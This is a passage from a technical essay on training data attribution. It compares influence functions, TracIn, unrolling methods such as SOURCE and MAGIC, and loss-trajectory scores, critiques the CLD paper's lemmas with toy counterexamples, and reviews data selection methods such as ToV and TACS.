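TRAK, a method by Park and colleagues, approximates the trained network with a simpler model for which the effects of removing training examples are well understood. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the parameters near their final values, which turns the problem into logistic regression with each image's gradient as the input. A random projection shortens these gradients, which have millions of entries, and a standard formula then estimates the effect of removing each training image. The projected gradients also provide an approximate Hessian,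 so the calculation is close to an influence function. To reduce noise, TRAK averages over several networks trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero. For each network, it must store every training image's projected gradient and the probability the network gives to the image's correct label.

### Following a change through later training

Unrolling methods follow the effect of removing an example through the actual training updates, so they do not assume that training has reached a minimum.

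*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines SGD-influence by comparing the real run with one that starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches, but skips training example z. Skipping z at step t shifts the parameters by (η/B)∇ℓ(θₜ, z). Each later update then multiplies the shift by approximately I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian for that update's batch. The calculation works backwards from the test gradient, so a single pass covers every training example. It needs the batch, learning rate and all the parameters from every step.

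The frog example shows how this relates to the inverse Hessian. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies a shift in θ₁ by 0.92 and a shift in θ₂ by 0.98. After 50 updates, about 1.5% of the shift in θ₁ remains, compared with 36% of the shift in θ₂. Removing an image from an entire long run shifts the parameters at every update. The remaining parts of these shifts add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.92) = 1.25 for θ₁ and 0.1/(1 − 0.98) = 5 for θ₂, the same multipliers as before. TracIn leaves out this decay and counts the immediate effect of an update in full, even if later updates would have produced the same result without it.

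SOURCE, the method introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, is an approximation that needs less compute. It divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradients and Hessian are constant within each, so it needs only a few checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments). For a segment of K updates and a direction with curvature σ, the multiplier is (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ. In a long segment this approaches 1/σ, as in an influence function. In a short one it is close to ηK in every direction, so the gradient dot product determines the ranking. If the frog model continued training from its optimum, the green frog would matter more over the first 30 or so updates, and the spotted frog after that. Because SOURCE can treat stages of training separately, it can also score examples from an earlier dataset.

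*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by fixing the random seed and the order of the data. It gives every training example a weight and works backwards through the entire run to calculate exactly how a small change in each weight would affect the final test loss. Predicting the effect of removing an example entirely still requires extrapolating linearly from that small change. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so MAGIC uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). REPLAY saves a few checkpoints and, as *GUILD* (2026) explains, re-runs the updates between them to recover the states in between.

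MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test loss, although the average loss over a held-out set counts as a single loss. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by measuring well-chosen combinations of test losses and estimating the individual scores from them.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes train for a few hundred steps first and apply the method only to the training that follows.

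Long runs can also cause numerical problems. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step it passed through, and over 30,518 steps even 0.4% compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵². By the end, 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite numbers. Negative curvature may be part of the reason, since it makes 1 − ησ greater than one, which causes small shifts to grow. Lee and colleagues got usable scores by restricting the calculation to short windows of training.

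### Which changes count towards a score

TracIn credits a training image only for updates that used it, although the checkpoint version relies on an assumption about when those updates happened. An influence function estimates how the final test loss would differ without the image. The loss-trajectory score only compares two series of loss changes, regardless of which images caused them.

In the frog example, when every update uses all 20 images, θ₁ never moves, so the losses on the green frogs and green toads stay at 0.5 and their loss-trajectory scores are undefined. Yet removing a green frog would raise the test loss, and removing a green toad would lower it. These effects do not appear in the log because they cancelled out during the run.

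The loss on each spotted frog equals the test loss at every step, so each frog's loss-trajectory score is +1. An identical photograph that the model never trained on would also score +1, even though it had no effect on the model.

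## Whether losses that move together show influence

A loss log does not record which image caused which change, so it takes an argument to get from the log to influence. In the CLD paper, Nagaraj and colleagues make that argument through gradients:

1. The change in an image's loss between two checkpoints is roughly its gradient times the change in the parameters.
2. If the loss changes of a training image correlate almost perfectly with those of the held-out set, their gradients must point in almost the same direction (Lemma 1).
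3. A model that trains only on such images therefore converges almost as well as one that trains on everything (Lemmas 2 and 3 and Theorem 1).
4. So the high-scoring images are the ones that help the model generalise.

The paper offers proofs for the claims about gradients and convergence, but the claim about helping appears only in prose. On the web page *CLD*, for example, the first author calls a sample whose loss changes follow the held-out ones "influential for generalization". Nagaraj and colleagues are more guarded in the earlier LTC paper, where they write that what LTC measures "closely aligns" with influence but is distinct from what attribution methods measure.

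### Loss changes as gradient times update

Write uₜ = θₜ − θₜ₋₁ for the change in the parameters between two checkpoints. The argument starts from the same approximation as TracIn:

Δₜ(z) ≈ ∇ℓ(θₜ₋₁, z) · uₜ.

If moving the parameters a distance d changes any gradient by at most βd, the error in this approximation is at most β‖uₜ‖²/2, which is small for short steps. Pruthi and colleagues confirmed the approximation's accuracy only for single updates of a small network. In the CLD procedure, uₜ covers an entire epoch, which usually contains hundreds of updates.

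Over such a distance, the gradient at the start can be a poor predictor of the change in loss. Take a model with one parameter θ and the loss ½(θ − 1)². At θ = 0 the gradient is −1, so the approximation predicts that a step to θ = 2 will lower the loss by 2. The loss is actually ½ at both points, because the step passes the minimum at θ = 1 and ends equally far on the other side.

A simple repair is to use the average gradient along the straight line from θₜ₋₁ to θₜ, because the loss change exactly equals uₜ times this average, however long the line is. The rest of the argument then applies to these averages, but any conclusion about the gradient at a particular checkpoint requires the gradient to stay roughly constant over an epoch.

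### What the correlation measures

Suppose that the gradients do stay constant, not just over an epoch but over the whole run. Let g be the gradient of the training image and h the average gradient of the held-out images. Their loss changes are g · uₜ and h · uₜ. If ū is the average update, the covariance of the two series is

(1/T) Σ [g · (uₜ − ū)] [h · (uₜ − ū)] = gᵀSh, where S = (1/T) Σ (uₜ − ū)(uₜ − ū)ᵀ.

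S is the covariance matrix of the updates. It describes how much they varied in each direction of parameter space. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the loss-trajectory score:

score = gᵀSh / √(gᵀSg · hᵀSh).

The score compares the two gradients, giving most weight to the directions in which the updates varied most. If the updates varied equally in all directions, S is a multiple of the identity matrix and the score is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is TracIn's dot product divided by the product of their lengths. If S is proportional to the inverse Hessian, the numerator is proportional to the influence-function estimate.

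The choice matters even in the small frog-and-toad model. The table shows the score each training image would get against the green frog with spots, calculated from the gradients and curvatures at the end of training.

| Training image | Score if S is the identity | Score if S is the inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Green frog | +0.71 | +0.45 |
| Spotted frog | +0.71 | +0.89 |
| Green toad | −0.71 | −0.45 |
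| Spotted toad | −0.71 | −0.89 |

With the inverse Hessian, the score ranks the spotted frog above the green one, as retraining did. But it still doesn't preserve the relative sizes of the influences. The influence-function estimate for the spotted toad was three times as large as the one for the spotted frog, while their scores here differ only in sign.

Near a minimum, we can work out the S that real training produces for a single direction with curvature σ. Each update pulls the parameter back towards the minimum by a fraction ησ of its distance, and the random choice of batch adds noise with variance v to the gradient. The pull and the noise balance when the parameter's variance is about ηv/(2σ). Two checkpoints far enough apart are nearly independent, so the change between them has twice that variance, ηv/σ.

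If the noise were equally strong in every direction, S would be proportional to 1/σ, the inverse Hessian. But for a classifier whose predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels, the gradient's variance v in each direction is proportional to the curvature σ, so v/σ is constant and S is a multiple of the identity. S is smaller still in very flat directions, where an epoch is too short for the pull to matter, whereas influence functions give these directions the most weight.

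This suggests that late in training the score should resemble a gradient cosine more than an influence function. But this reasoning applies only once the model has settled at a constant learning rate, and the log also includes the large changes at the start of training and after each cut in the learning rate. If a few big updates in similar directions account for most of the variation, S has one dominant direction. Two gradients then get a score close to +1 if both have clear components of the same sign along that direction, even if they have little else in common.

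### Lemma 1 and its proof

According to Lemma 1, if a training image has a score of at least 1 − ε, then on most steps the cosine between its gradient and the average held-out gradient is at least 1 − ε′, where ε′ goes to zero as ε does.

The proof begins with a perfect correlation. The two series of loss changes then lie exactly on a line, so

gₜ · uₜ = c (hₜ · uₜ) + k for every t,

where c is positive and k is a constant. The gradients now have a subscript because they may change during training. Nagaraj and colleagues set k to zero, which leaves (gₜ − c hₜ) · uₜ = 0. The difference between the two gradients (after scaling) is thus orthogonal to the update at every step. They also assume that the updates are varied enough that no fixed non-zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. From this they conclude that the difference must be zero, so gₜ = c hₜ and the gradients point in the same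 direction. The case of a nearly perfect correlation is supposed to follow by continuity.

Setting k to zero brings back the average trend that Pearson's correlation ignores. That trend separated image D from the held-out average in the earlier worked example, where k was 0.6. The authors argue that average changes are small compared with their variation, since losses eventually approach zero. This is reasonable for a long log. An untrained network's loss on CIFAR-100 is about 4.6. If it falls to zero over four of the 164 epochs, the average change is 0.028 and the standard deviation is about six times larger. In a log of four epochs, like D's, the assumption can fail badly.

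The assumption about varied updates is equivalent to requiring the updates to span the entire parameter space, although the paper describes it as weaker. If the updates did not span the space, some non-zero vector would be orthogonal to all of them, which the assumption rules out. The ResNet-18 in the ImageNet experiments has 11.7 million parameters, but its log contains 90 changes, which can span at most 90 dimensions. Even counting each batch separately would give only about 446,000 updates at a batch size of 256.

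The lemma's wording partly allows for this, because it refers to "the relevant parameter subspace", which could mean the space the updates span. The lemma would then compare only the parts of the two gradients that lie in that space. The parts outside it had no first-order effect on the logged losses, but they could matter in another run, such as one without the image or one on a coreset.

Continuity also gives little practical assurance that highly correlated loss changes come from similar gradients, even in two dimensions with fixed gradients. Suppose the variance of the updates is 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. Gradients of (0.82, 0.58) and (0.82, −0.58) have a cosine of only 0.33, but their loss changes have a correlation of 0.99. If the second variance is 0.0001, the loss changes can have a correlation of 0.99 even when the gradients point in nearly opposite directions,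 with a cosine of −0.96. A perfect correlation would still imply perfect alignment in both cases, but no real image has one.

### A counterexample with two parameters

The most serious gap is in the step that sets the difference between the gradients to zero. The assumption rules out a fixed vector orthogonal to every update. But the difference gₜ − c hₜ can change from step to step, so it can be orthogonal to the update at each step without ever being zero.

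Suppose a model has two parameters, and updates of varying size alternate between them. The held-out gradient is always (1, 1). The training image's gradient is (1, −10) whenever the update changes the first parameter and (−10, 1) whenever it changes the second.

| Step | Update | Held-out loss change | Training image's gradient | Training image's loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.3, 0) | −0.3 | (1, −10) | −0.3 |
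| 2 | (0, −0.1) | −0.1 | (−10, 1) | −0.1 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | (1, −10) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0, −0.4) | −0.4 | (−10, 1) | −0.4 |

The loss changes are identical, so the score is +1 and k is exactly zero. The updates span both dimensions. But at every step, the cosine between the gradients is (1 − 10)/(√2 · √101), or about −0.63.

An update on the training image alone would also raise the held-out loss. At step 1, it would move the parameters by −η(1, −10) and raise that loss by about 9η. The same holds at the other steps. TracIn would therefore count the image as an opponent at every checkpoint, while the loss-trajectory score ranks it first.

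Real gradients are unlikely to swing back and forth like this, but the example also works without abrupt switching. If the updates turn gradually from the first direction to the second, the image's gradient can turn with them so that its mismatch with the held-out gradient stays orthogonal to the current update. With a mismatch of length 10, the cosine drifts from about −0.62 to +0.77 while the loss changes stay identical. A slow turn helps the lemma only if the updates cover all the relevant directions before the gradient has turned much.

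This kind of mismatch can arise much more easily in a large network, because two unrelated vectors with millions of entries are nearly orthogonal. Suppose that a training image and a held-out image have gradients of length 1 that share a component of length 0.3 and are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine is 0.09. Training tends to move along directions that lower the loss on many images at once, so the standard deviation of the updates might be 20 times larger along the shared direction than along the direction specific to either image. The correlation between the loss changes would then be about 0.98. I think this is a more likely source of error than the two-parameter case, because it only requires that the images have something in common and that the updates vary mostly along the direction they share.

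Yang and colleagues make a similar inference in S2L, where they prove that examples with similar loss trajectories have similar gradients during training. Any such theorem needs an assumption that excludes cases like the one in the table, where the trajectories are identical. With this result, S2L can use one example to represent another that affects the model in the same way, whereas CLD would keep both if their losses followed the held-out losses closely enough.

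### From aligned gradients to convergence

Suppose that Lemma 1 is true and the high-scoring images have gradients close to the held-out gradient. The scores come from a run on all the training data, but the goal is to train a new model on the coreset alone. Lemma 2 is meant to show that the alignment in the full-data run also holds in the coreset run.

Let dₜ be the distance between the parameters of the two runs after t steps, and suppose that no gradient is ever longer than M. With β as before, Lemma 2 gives the following bound for every image in the coreset:

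cosine ≥ 1 − κ, where κ = ε′ + 4βdₜ/M + 3β²dₜ²/M².

The formula compares the possible change in the gradients with M, their greatest possible length, when it should compare it with their actual length. Suppose M is 10, β is 1, dₜ is 0.1, and both gradients are (0.1, 0) in the full run. In the coreset run they could be (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). These are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, but the formula gives a cosine of at least 0.96. Gradients are often much shorter than M late in training, so this problem can arise in ordinary cases.

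Nothing in the proof keeps dₜ small either. Lemma 2 assumes that training on the subset follows nearly the same path as training on the full dataset, and the proof does not derive this from the scores. The web page *CLD* nevertheless says that those who train on high-scoring subsets "follow the same optimization path as the full dataset", up to a small deviation. This is also doubtful in practice. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, a tiny change to one weight made two networks diverge within three epochs, and removing 90% of the training images is a much bigger change.

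Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They note that a smaller coreset can be more selective about scores, which reduces ε′, but may represent the full dataset less well, which increases dₜ. The theory does not determine which effect is larger.

### A small angle is not a small distance

Lemma 3 relates the alignment to the direction and speed of training. Let F(θ) be the average loss over the population of images from which the data come, and let δ be the greatest distance between ∇F and the average held-out gradient. Lemma 3 shows that the average gradient of the coreset is within M√(2κ) + δ of ∇F.

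The proof depends on a formula for the distance between a coreset image's gradient a and the held-out gradient b, with an angle φ between them:

‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos φ).

The last term is at most 2M²κ. The proof uses this as a bound on the whole expression, which is valid only if the two gradients have the same length. If b is (1, 0) and a is (0.1, 0), the angle between them is zero but the distance is 0.9. At the first step, the two runs have the same parameters, so with perfect alignment κ is zero and Lemma 3 would bound the distance by δ.

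A high score does not show that a training example has much influence, because the score does not measure the size of the example's gradient. Images the network has already learned have small gradients, so training on a coreset of them would hardly change the model, even if they all scored highly and every gradient pointed in the right direction.

One could probably repair this part of the theory. If the coreset's gradient has the right direction but a tenth of the right length, training on it amounts to training with a tenth of the learning rate. A theorem could allow for this by setting a lower limit on the gradient's length, but one would then have to measure that length as well as the score.

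### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 combines these results. If the model trains on the coreset for T steps with a learning rate η of at most 1/β, then

min ‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2(F(θ₀) − F*)/(ηT) + (M√(2κ) + δ)² + βηM²,

where the minimum is over the T steps and F* is the lowest value that F can approach. The first term on the right shrinks as training goes on. The middle term contains the errors from imperfect alignment and from an unrepresentative held-out set, and more training does not remove it. The last term comes from the size of the steps.

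The left side of the bound is the smallest squared gradient during the run. A small value means that the model came close to a point where the population loss is flat. The loss there may still be high, since a plateau is also flat, and the bound does not compare the two models' accuracy.

The bound is informative only if its right side is below M², because the assumptions already limit every squared gradient to M². The alignment error alone contributes 2M²κ, so the theorem adds nothing once κ reaches 0.5. At the highest permitted learning rate, η = 1/β, the last term by itself equals M². The bound is therefore informative only when alignment is good and the learning rate is well below its limit.

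The alignment condition also has to hold for every image in the coreset, but the selection procedure takes a fixed number of top-ranked images from each class, whatever their scores. For a coreset of 75% of the data, the guarantee therefore depends on images from the lower half of the ranking. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the whole coreset at once, but the experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay.

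The theorem in its present form gives little reason to expect training on a CLD coreset to converge. Training may still converge, since a method can work even if its proof is wrong. The accuracy of the coresets is a separate question.

### Why high scores are not necessary

Nagaraj and colleagues also draw a corollary from Theorem 1 that a coreset can match the convergence of full training only if its images have near-maximal scores and the held-out set is representative. Theorem 1 can show that high scores are sufficient for good convergence, but not that they are necessary, because it gives only an upper bound on the gradient. That bound can be loose, so a coreset with low scores might still converge well.

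The full training set is itself a counterexample. It matches the convergence of full training by definition, and it contains all the low-scoring images.

Smaller sets can do the same, because gradients can cancel. Two images with gradients of (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an average gradient of (1, 0). If the held-out gradient is also (1, 0), training on the pair moves the model in exactly the right direction, even though each image's gradient has a cosine of only 0.20 with the held-out gradient. The proof of Lemma 3 does not cover such cases because it replaces the distance of the average gradient with the average of the individual distances. Cancellation is important for choosing a coreset because a varied set of images can represent the data well even if no single image resembles the average.

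### From convergence to helping

Even with a perfect theory of convergence, we could not determine whether a particular high-scoring image helps. An identical photograph outside the training set gets the same score, although it cannot have affected the model.

One can defend the score as an estimate of what an image would do if the model trained on it, which is also what TracIn's checkpoint formula estimates. That is exactly what one wants for choosing future data. This defense is fair, but it means giving up the claim that one can tell from the log what an image did in the actual run. As a check, one could score a few thousand training images and an equal number of similar images left out of training. If the two sets of scores had nearly the same distribution, then whether the model trained on an image would make little difference to its score.

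The pairwise score is symmetric, as are TracIn's dot product and the influence-function formula. This symmetry is a source of error in all three methods. In the frog model, the estimated influence between the spotted toad and a spotted training frog is −0.19 in both directions, but retraining gives −0.13 for the toad's effect on the frog and −0.24 for the frog's effect on the toad. Unlike the correlation, TracIn and influence functions estimate the effect of a definite change to the training set.

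### Copies

Suppose the frog-and-toad dataset is expanded to include 100 copies of each image, 2,000 in total, and every update trains on all of them. The average gradient is unchanged, so the training run is identical and every loss-trajectory score stays the same. But removing one spotted frog now raises the test loss by 0.0006 instead of 0.097, because there are 300 spotted frogs rather than three.

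TracIn's checkpoint scores do not change either, because they depend only on the gradients and the learning rate. The influence-function estimate falls from 0.063 to 0.0006, in line with the actual effect, because it includes the number of training images and the curvature they create together.

Copies do not change the ranking when every image has the same number of them, but real datasets are uneven. A class may contain 50 near-identical photographs of a common frog and one photograph of a rare kind. The common photographs will probably all score high because they resemble most of the held-out frogs, even though any one of them is dispensable.

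### An image's effect on its own loss

Training on an image directly lowers the loss on that image. Each update that includes an image z changes its loss by about −(η/B)‖∇ℓ(z)‖² through its own gradient, where B is the batch size. Held-out images get no such reduction. This direct effect matters little for a typical frog image, because training on thousands of other frog images also lowers its loss. For an atypical one, training on the image itself may account for most of the fall.

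These updates can lower the score. Suppose that an unusual frog, if left out of the training set, would have the same loss changes as the held-out average, −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 and 0. Its score would be +1. If the frog is in the training set, the network gradually memorises it, and the updates from training on it add changes of 0, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6. Its total changes are then −0.5, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6, and its score drops to −0.59. The drop is due entirely to training on the frog, but the score does not measure whether that training raised or lowered the loss on other frogs.

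If an image's own updates have most of their effect early in training, when the held-out loss is also falling fastest, they raise the score instead. Whether the score is too high or too low therefore depends on when the network memorises the image.

### Why a good dataset still has conflicting examples

In the LTC paper, Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that the scores can show which training samples introduce conflicting signals. A negative score can come from opposing gradients, but these are normal in a trained model even when all the labels are correct.

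At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training images add up to zero. Their dot products with any held-out image's gradient therefore also add up to zero, so if some images are proponents, others must be opponents. In the frog model, the green toads pull θ₁ down and the green frogs pull it up. The toads are opponents for a green frog in the test set, but a model trained without them would classify every green animal as a frog.

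The same is true of the loss-trajectory score to the extent that the gradients stay fixed near the minimum, because the covariances gᵀSh also add up to zero. Deleting the images with negative scores would move the model to a new minimum, where some of the remaining images would still have to pull against the others.

### When the ranking may still be useful

The best reply to these objections is that selecting data only requires the score to rank examples roughly correctly, which does not depend on a theorem about correlations close to 1. There is a good reason to think the score sometimes could.

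If an example's gradient stays fixed, each change in its loss is the dot product of that gradient with a parameter update. A log of 90 epochs then records 90 projections of a gradient that has millions of entries. If the updates pointed in random directions, the correlation between two examples' logs would estimate the cosine between their gradients, with a standard error of about 0.1 when the cosine is small. TRAK relies on the same property when it shortens gradients with a random projection, but it chooses the directions itself and computes the gradients at a single set of parameters. An ordinary loss log could provide a rough version of this projection without requiring a gradient computation for each image.

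Losses that move together are a rough sign of influence, and how rough depends on two conditions. The updates must vary in the directions in which the images' gradients differ, and the gradients must change slowly enough that measurements from different epochs are comparable. Ordinary training picks updates that lower the loss, so it guarantees neither condition. Methods that choose the updates deliberately can better meet the first.

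*ClusterUCB* (2025), which presents a method for choosing data to fine-tune language models, gives some evidence on how fast gradients change. The method groups training examples by the cosine similarity of their gradients at the start of training. *ClusterUCB* tested whether these groups stayed useful at later checkpoints, using 150 groups and a random 5% of the data. Recall based on the number of samples and recall based on influence both declined on most benchmarks as training went on, but the influence-based recall was still high late in training. This is mildly encouraging for the loss-trajectory score, at least in fine-tuning. Gradients probably change much more when a network is trained from random parameters, as the networks in the CLD experiments were.

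Yang and colleagues found that examples with similar loss trajectories on a language model with 70 million parameters also had similar trajectories on one with 2.8 billion, even where the overall trends differed between the models. The similarity must therefore reflect something about the examples, not just accidents of one run. The examples could share gradients, but they could equally share a level of difficulty, since easy examples tend to be easy for both models.

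A direct test would take little compute. One could compute the gradients of a few hundred training images at several checkpoints and see whether their average cosine with the held-out gradient ranks the images in the same order as the loss-trajectory score. Comparing images that the network learned at about the same time would keep difficulty alone from producing the agreement. If the rankings matched, the score would be a substitute for gradient alignment that takes less compute. It would still rate 50 near-identical frog images about equally, and only retraining or a method that accounts for the other training images could show that 49 of them were unnecessary.

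## Measuring loss changes after a deliberate change to the model

The loss-trajectory score depends on the updates made during an ordinary training run. In several other methods, the experimenter also records the loss on each training example but chooses how to change the parameters. Some methods train the model briefly on the held-out data and measure which training losses change. Others perturb the parameters at random and measure which losses move together. Because the experimenter knows what changed the parameters, inferring influence from the losses requires a much shorter argument.

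### One step on the held-out data

Suppose the model takes one gradient step on the held-out loss L, from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ). If the step is small, the loss on a training image z changes by

ℓ(θ′, z) − ℓ(θ, z) ≈ ∇ℓ(θ, z) · (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇ℓ(θ, z) · ∇L(θ).

The fall in z's loss after a step on the held-out data estimates how far the held-out loss would fall after a step on z with the same learning rate, because a dot product does not depend on the order of its two terms. This estimate is one checkpoint's term in TracIn's sum. TracIn computes a gradient for every training image, but this method needs only the gradient of L. Each training image is just run through the network twice (two forward passes) to get its loss before and after the step.

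The frog-and-toad model ends training with parameters (0, 0.5). One step at a learning rate of 0.1 on the test image, the green frog with spots, moves them to (0.05, 0.55).

| Training image | Loss before | Loss after | Change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green frog | 0.500 | 0.451 | −0.049 | −0.050 |
| Spotted frog | 0.125 | 0.101 | −0.024 | −0.025 |
| Green toad | 0.500 | 0.551 | +0.051 | +0.050 |
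| Spotted toad | 1.125 | 1.201 | +0.076 | +0.075 |

The green animals had no loss-trajectory score because θ₁ never changed during the ordinary run. The deliberate step changes θ₁, and the loss changes for the green frog and green toad have opposite signs, as they should. The sizes of these loss changes are also meaningful, since no correlation has rescaled them. But the result is still a TracIn term, so it ranks the green frog above the spotted one, while retraining gave the opposite order.

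### Mirrored influence

Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, proposed that this symmetry roughly holds for full training as well as for single steps. They compare two quantities for a group of training images G and a test set Q:

- the change in the loss on Q when G joins the training set;
- the change in the loss on G when Q joins the training set.

The hypothesis is that the two are correlated across groups, though they cannot be equal in general. In the frog model, removing the spotted toad affected a spotted frog's loss quite differently from how removing that frog affected the toad's loss.

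Ko and colleagues could test single images with logistic regression, where training has almost no noise. The Pearson correlation between the two quantities was 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on two simpler datasets, although the rank correlations were lower, at 0.73 to 0.90. For a convolutional network trained by stochastic gradient descent, noise hid the effects of single images, so they used 30 groups of images and gave each group a different share of wrong labels, from none to all. The rank correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.88. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any score that detects wrong labels would put those 30 groups in nearly the same order. It does not show that the symmetry holds between two correctly labelled images of the same class.

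Retraining with the test data added would be slow, so Ko and colleagues' method, Forward-INF, starts from the finished model and takes several steps that raise the loss on the test image. The training images whose losses rise most get the highest scores. They chose to raise the loss because a well-learned image has a tiny gradient, so lowering its loss further would barely change the model. In their experiments, raising and lowering the loss worked about equally well.

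One test of Forward-INF used training images as queries and checked whether each method ranked the identical training image first. On CIFAR-10, Forward-INF did so for every query, the best version of influence functions for 45%, and TracIn for at most 6%. With one small step, Forward-INF should give nearly the same ranking as TracIn with a single checkpoint, so the gap suggests that Forward-INF's steps go well beyond the range where the linear approximation holds. TracIn often uses only the last layer's gradients in large models, which may also contribute to the gap. Forward-INF is good at finding copies because unlearning an image raises the loss on an exact copy by the same amount, while the losses on similar images need not rise as much. But an exact copy can have little influence, so the test does not establish that Forward-INF measures influence.

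### Choosing data by training on the validation set

*Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari, 2026) uses the same symmetry to choose fine-tuning data. The method first trains a model on a small random part of the data pool. After each epoch, it copies the model, trains the copy for one epoch on the validation set at a tenth of the learning rate, and records how much the loss changes on each remaining example in the pool. An example's score is its average loss change over the epochs.

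The main experiments used Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 pool examples for the first stage, 1,024 validation examples and 8,192 selected examples. The ToV selections gave a lower test loss than random selections in all five combinations of target and pool. In four of the five, they also beat LESS, a gradient method that fine-tunes on part of the pool and compares each candidate's gradient with the target's at several checkpoints. However, half of each reported ToV selection consisted of random examples, added for diversity. The LESS selections contained only top-scoring examples, so some of ToV's advantage may come from the random half.

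Jain and colleagues also tried a version that scores the absolute size of the loss change for each token (a word or piece of a word), so examples whose loss rises can score as highly as those whose loss falls. According to the derivation above, training on an example whose loss rises should harm performance on the target. Yet this version also clearly beat random selection in instruction tuning. The method may therefore partly detect whether an example is relevant to the target, regardless of whether it helps.

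Jain and colleagues connect the approach to influence functions, but for a different version of the algorithm from the one used for their main results. In the main version, every validation epoch starts from a model that has trained only on the pool, so the score captures immediate effects, as TracIn does. In the other version, the copy keeps its validation updates and continues training on the pool alongside the original. Training on the pool then undoes each update quickly in directions of high curvature and slowly in flat ones. They prove that if training converges to a strict minimum, the average score approaches the influence-function formula, including the inverse Hessian.

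In the frog model, if the test frog gets a small extra weight ε and training on all the images settles at its new minimum, the loss falls by 0.625ε on a green frog and by 1.25ε on a spotted frog. This settled response ranks the spotted frog first, as retraining and an influence function do, whereas the immediate response ranks the frogs as TracIn does.

Fine-tuned models rarely reach a strict minimum. For a linear model with more parameters than training examples, Jain and colleagues derive a different limit. It depends on the features that the candidate and the target share but the first-stage data do not cover.

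### The path on which the model is tested

An example's loss can respond differently at different points in training, so its score depends on which checkpoints the method uses. The ideal checkpoints would come from a training run on the selected data, but that run can only happen after the selection. LESS and ToV instead use checkpoints from a run on part of the pool.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, call the resulting sensitivity "reference-path dependence". They ran LESS with six different sets of warm-up data, keeping the pool, target and scoring rule the same. The overlap between pairs of top-500 selections ranged from 7% to 67%, with a median of 42%. After fine-tuning on the selections, scores on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, ranged from 57.4 to 62.6.

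How serious this is depends on how one chooses the warm-up data. In a further experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the selections from two warm-ups overlapped by 65% on average when the warm-ups used random samples of a pool called Dolly, but by 24% when they used different clusters of similar examples. LESS normally takes a random sample, so the first figure is closer to ordinary use, though it still means that about a third of the selection changed with the draw.

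Their alternative, Target-Aligned Candidate Selection (TACS), builds the path from the target examples alone. It fine-tunes the base model on them for T epochs, saves the model after the first epoch and the last, and gives each candidate z the score

s(z) = [ℓ(θ₁, z) − ℓ(θ_T, z)] / ℓ(θ₁, z),

with a small minimum value for the denominator. The score starts from the first epoch rather than the untrained model because the earliest changes may mostly reflect formatting. To limit overfitting, TACS freezes the model and trains only a very small set of added weights. It sets T by checking whether what the model learns from some of the target examples carries over to the others.

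Dividing by the initial loss changes the ranking. If one candidate's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.6 and another's from 0.5 to 0.3, the first has the larger drop but scores 0.1, while the second scores 0.4. This helps keep out mislabelled examples with high losses. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, substantially fewer of the selected images were mislabelled when the drop was divided. Dividing also makes the score less like a measure of influence, because the undivided drop adds up gradient dot products along the training path, while the divided drop favours examples that the model can almost master by learning the target task.

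The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 5% of each of four instruction datasets. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BBH consists of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Task | No fine-tuning | Random | LESS | ToV | TACS | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.2 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 54.4 |
| TyDiQA | 42.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 57.5 | 60.9 | 52.0 |
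| BBH | 48.6 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 47.3 |

We can learn little about the scores from the MMLU and BBH rows, because on average no selection beat the model without fine-tuning. Targeted selection clearly worked on TyDiQA, where TACS beat LESS by 3.3 points on one pool and 2.1 on another, and was slightly behind on the other two.

Training on different parts of the ranking is a better test of the score itself. Yang and colleagues sorted the Dolly pool by its TACS score for TyDiQA and fine-tuned separate models on seven slices, each containing 5% of the pool. The model trained on the top slice scored 63.6, and the one trained on the middle slice, where the average TACS score was close to zero, scored 43.8. The model trained on the bottom slice scored 27.3, far below the 42.0 of the model with no fine-tuning. So groups with strongly negative TACS scores harmed performance on this task.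 One would want this kind of evidence before calling examples with negative loss-trajectory scores harmful.

The target path no longer depends on a sample of the pool, but for TyDiQA it depends heavily on only nine target examples, on which TACS trained for 64 epochs. It is also still a substitute for the path the model will take when it trains on the selected data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a warm-up on the pool can carry useful information about the pool, and under their theory such a warm-up can do better on average.

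### When covariance does measure influence

Methods that perturb the model at random do not have to train on the target first. The loss covariance matches an influence function only if the covariance matrix of the parameter changes is proportional to the inverse Hessian. Ordinary training does not generally produce such changes, but one can design perturbations with this covariance.

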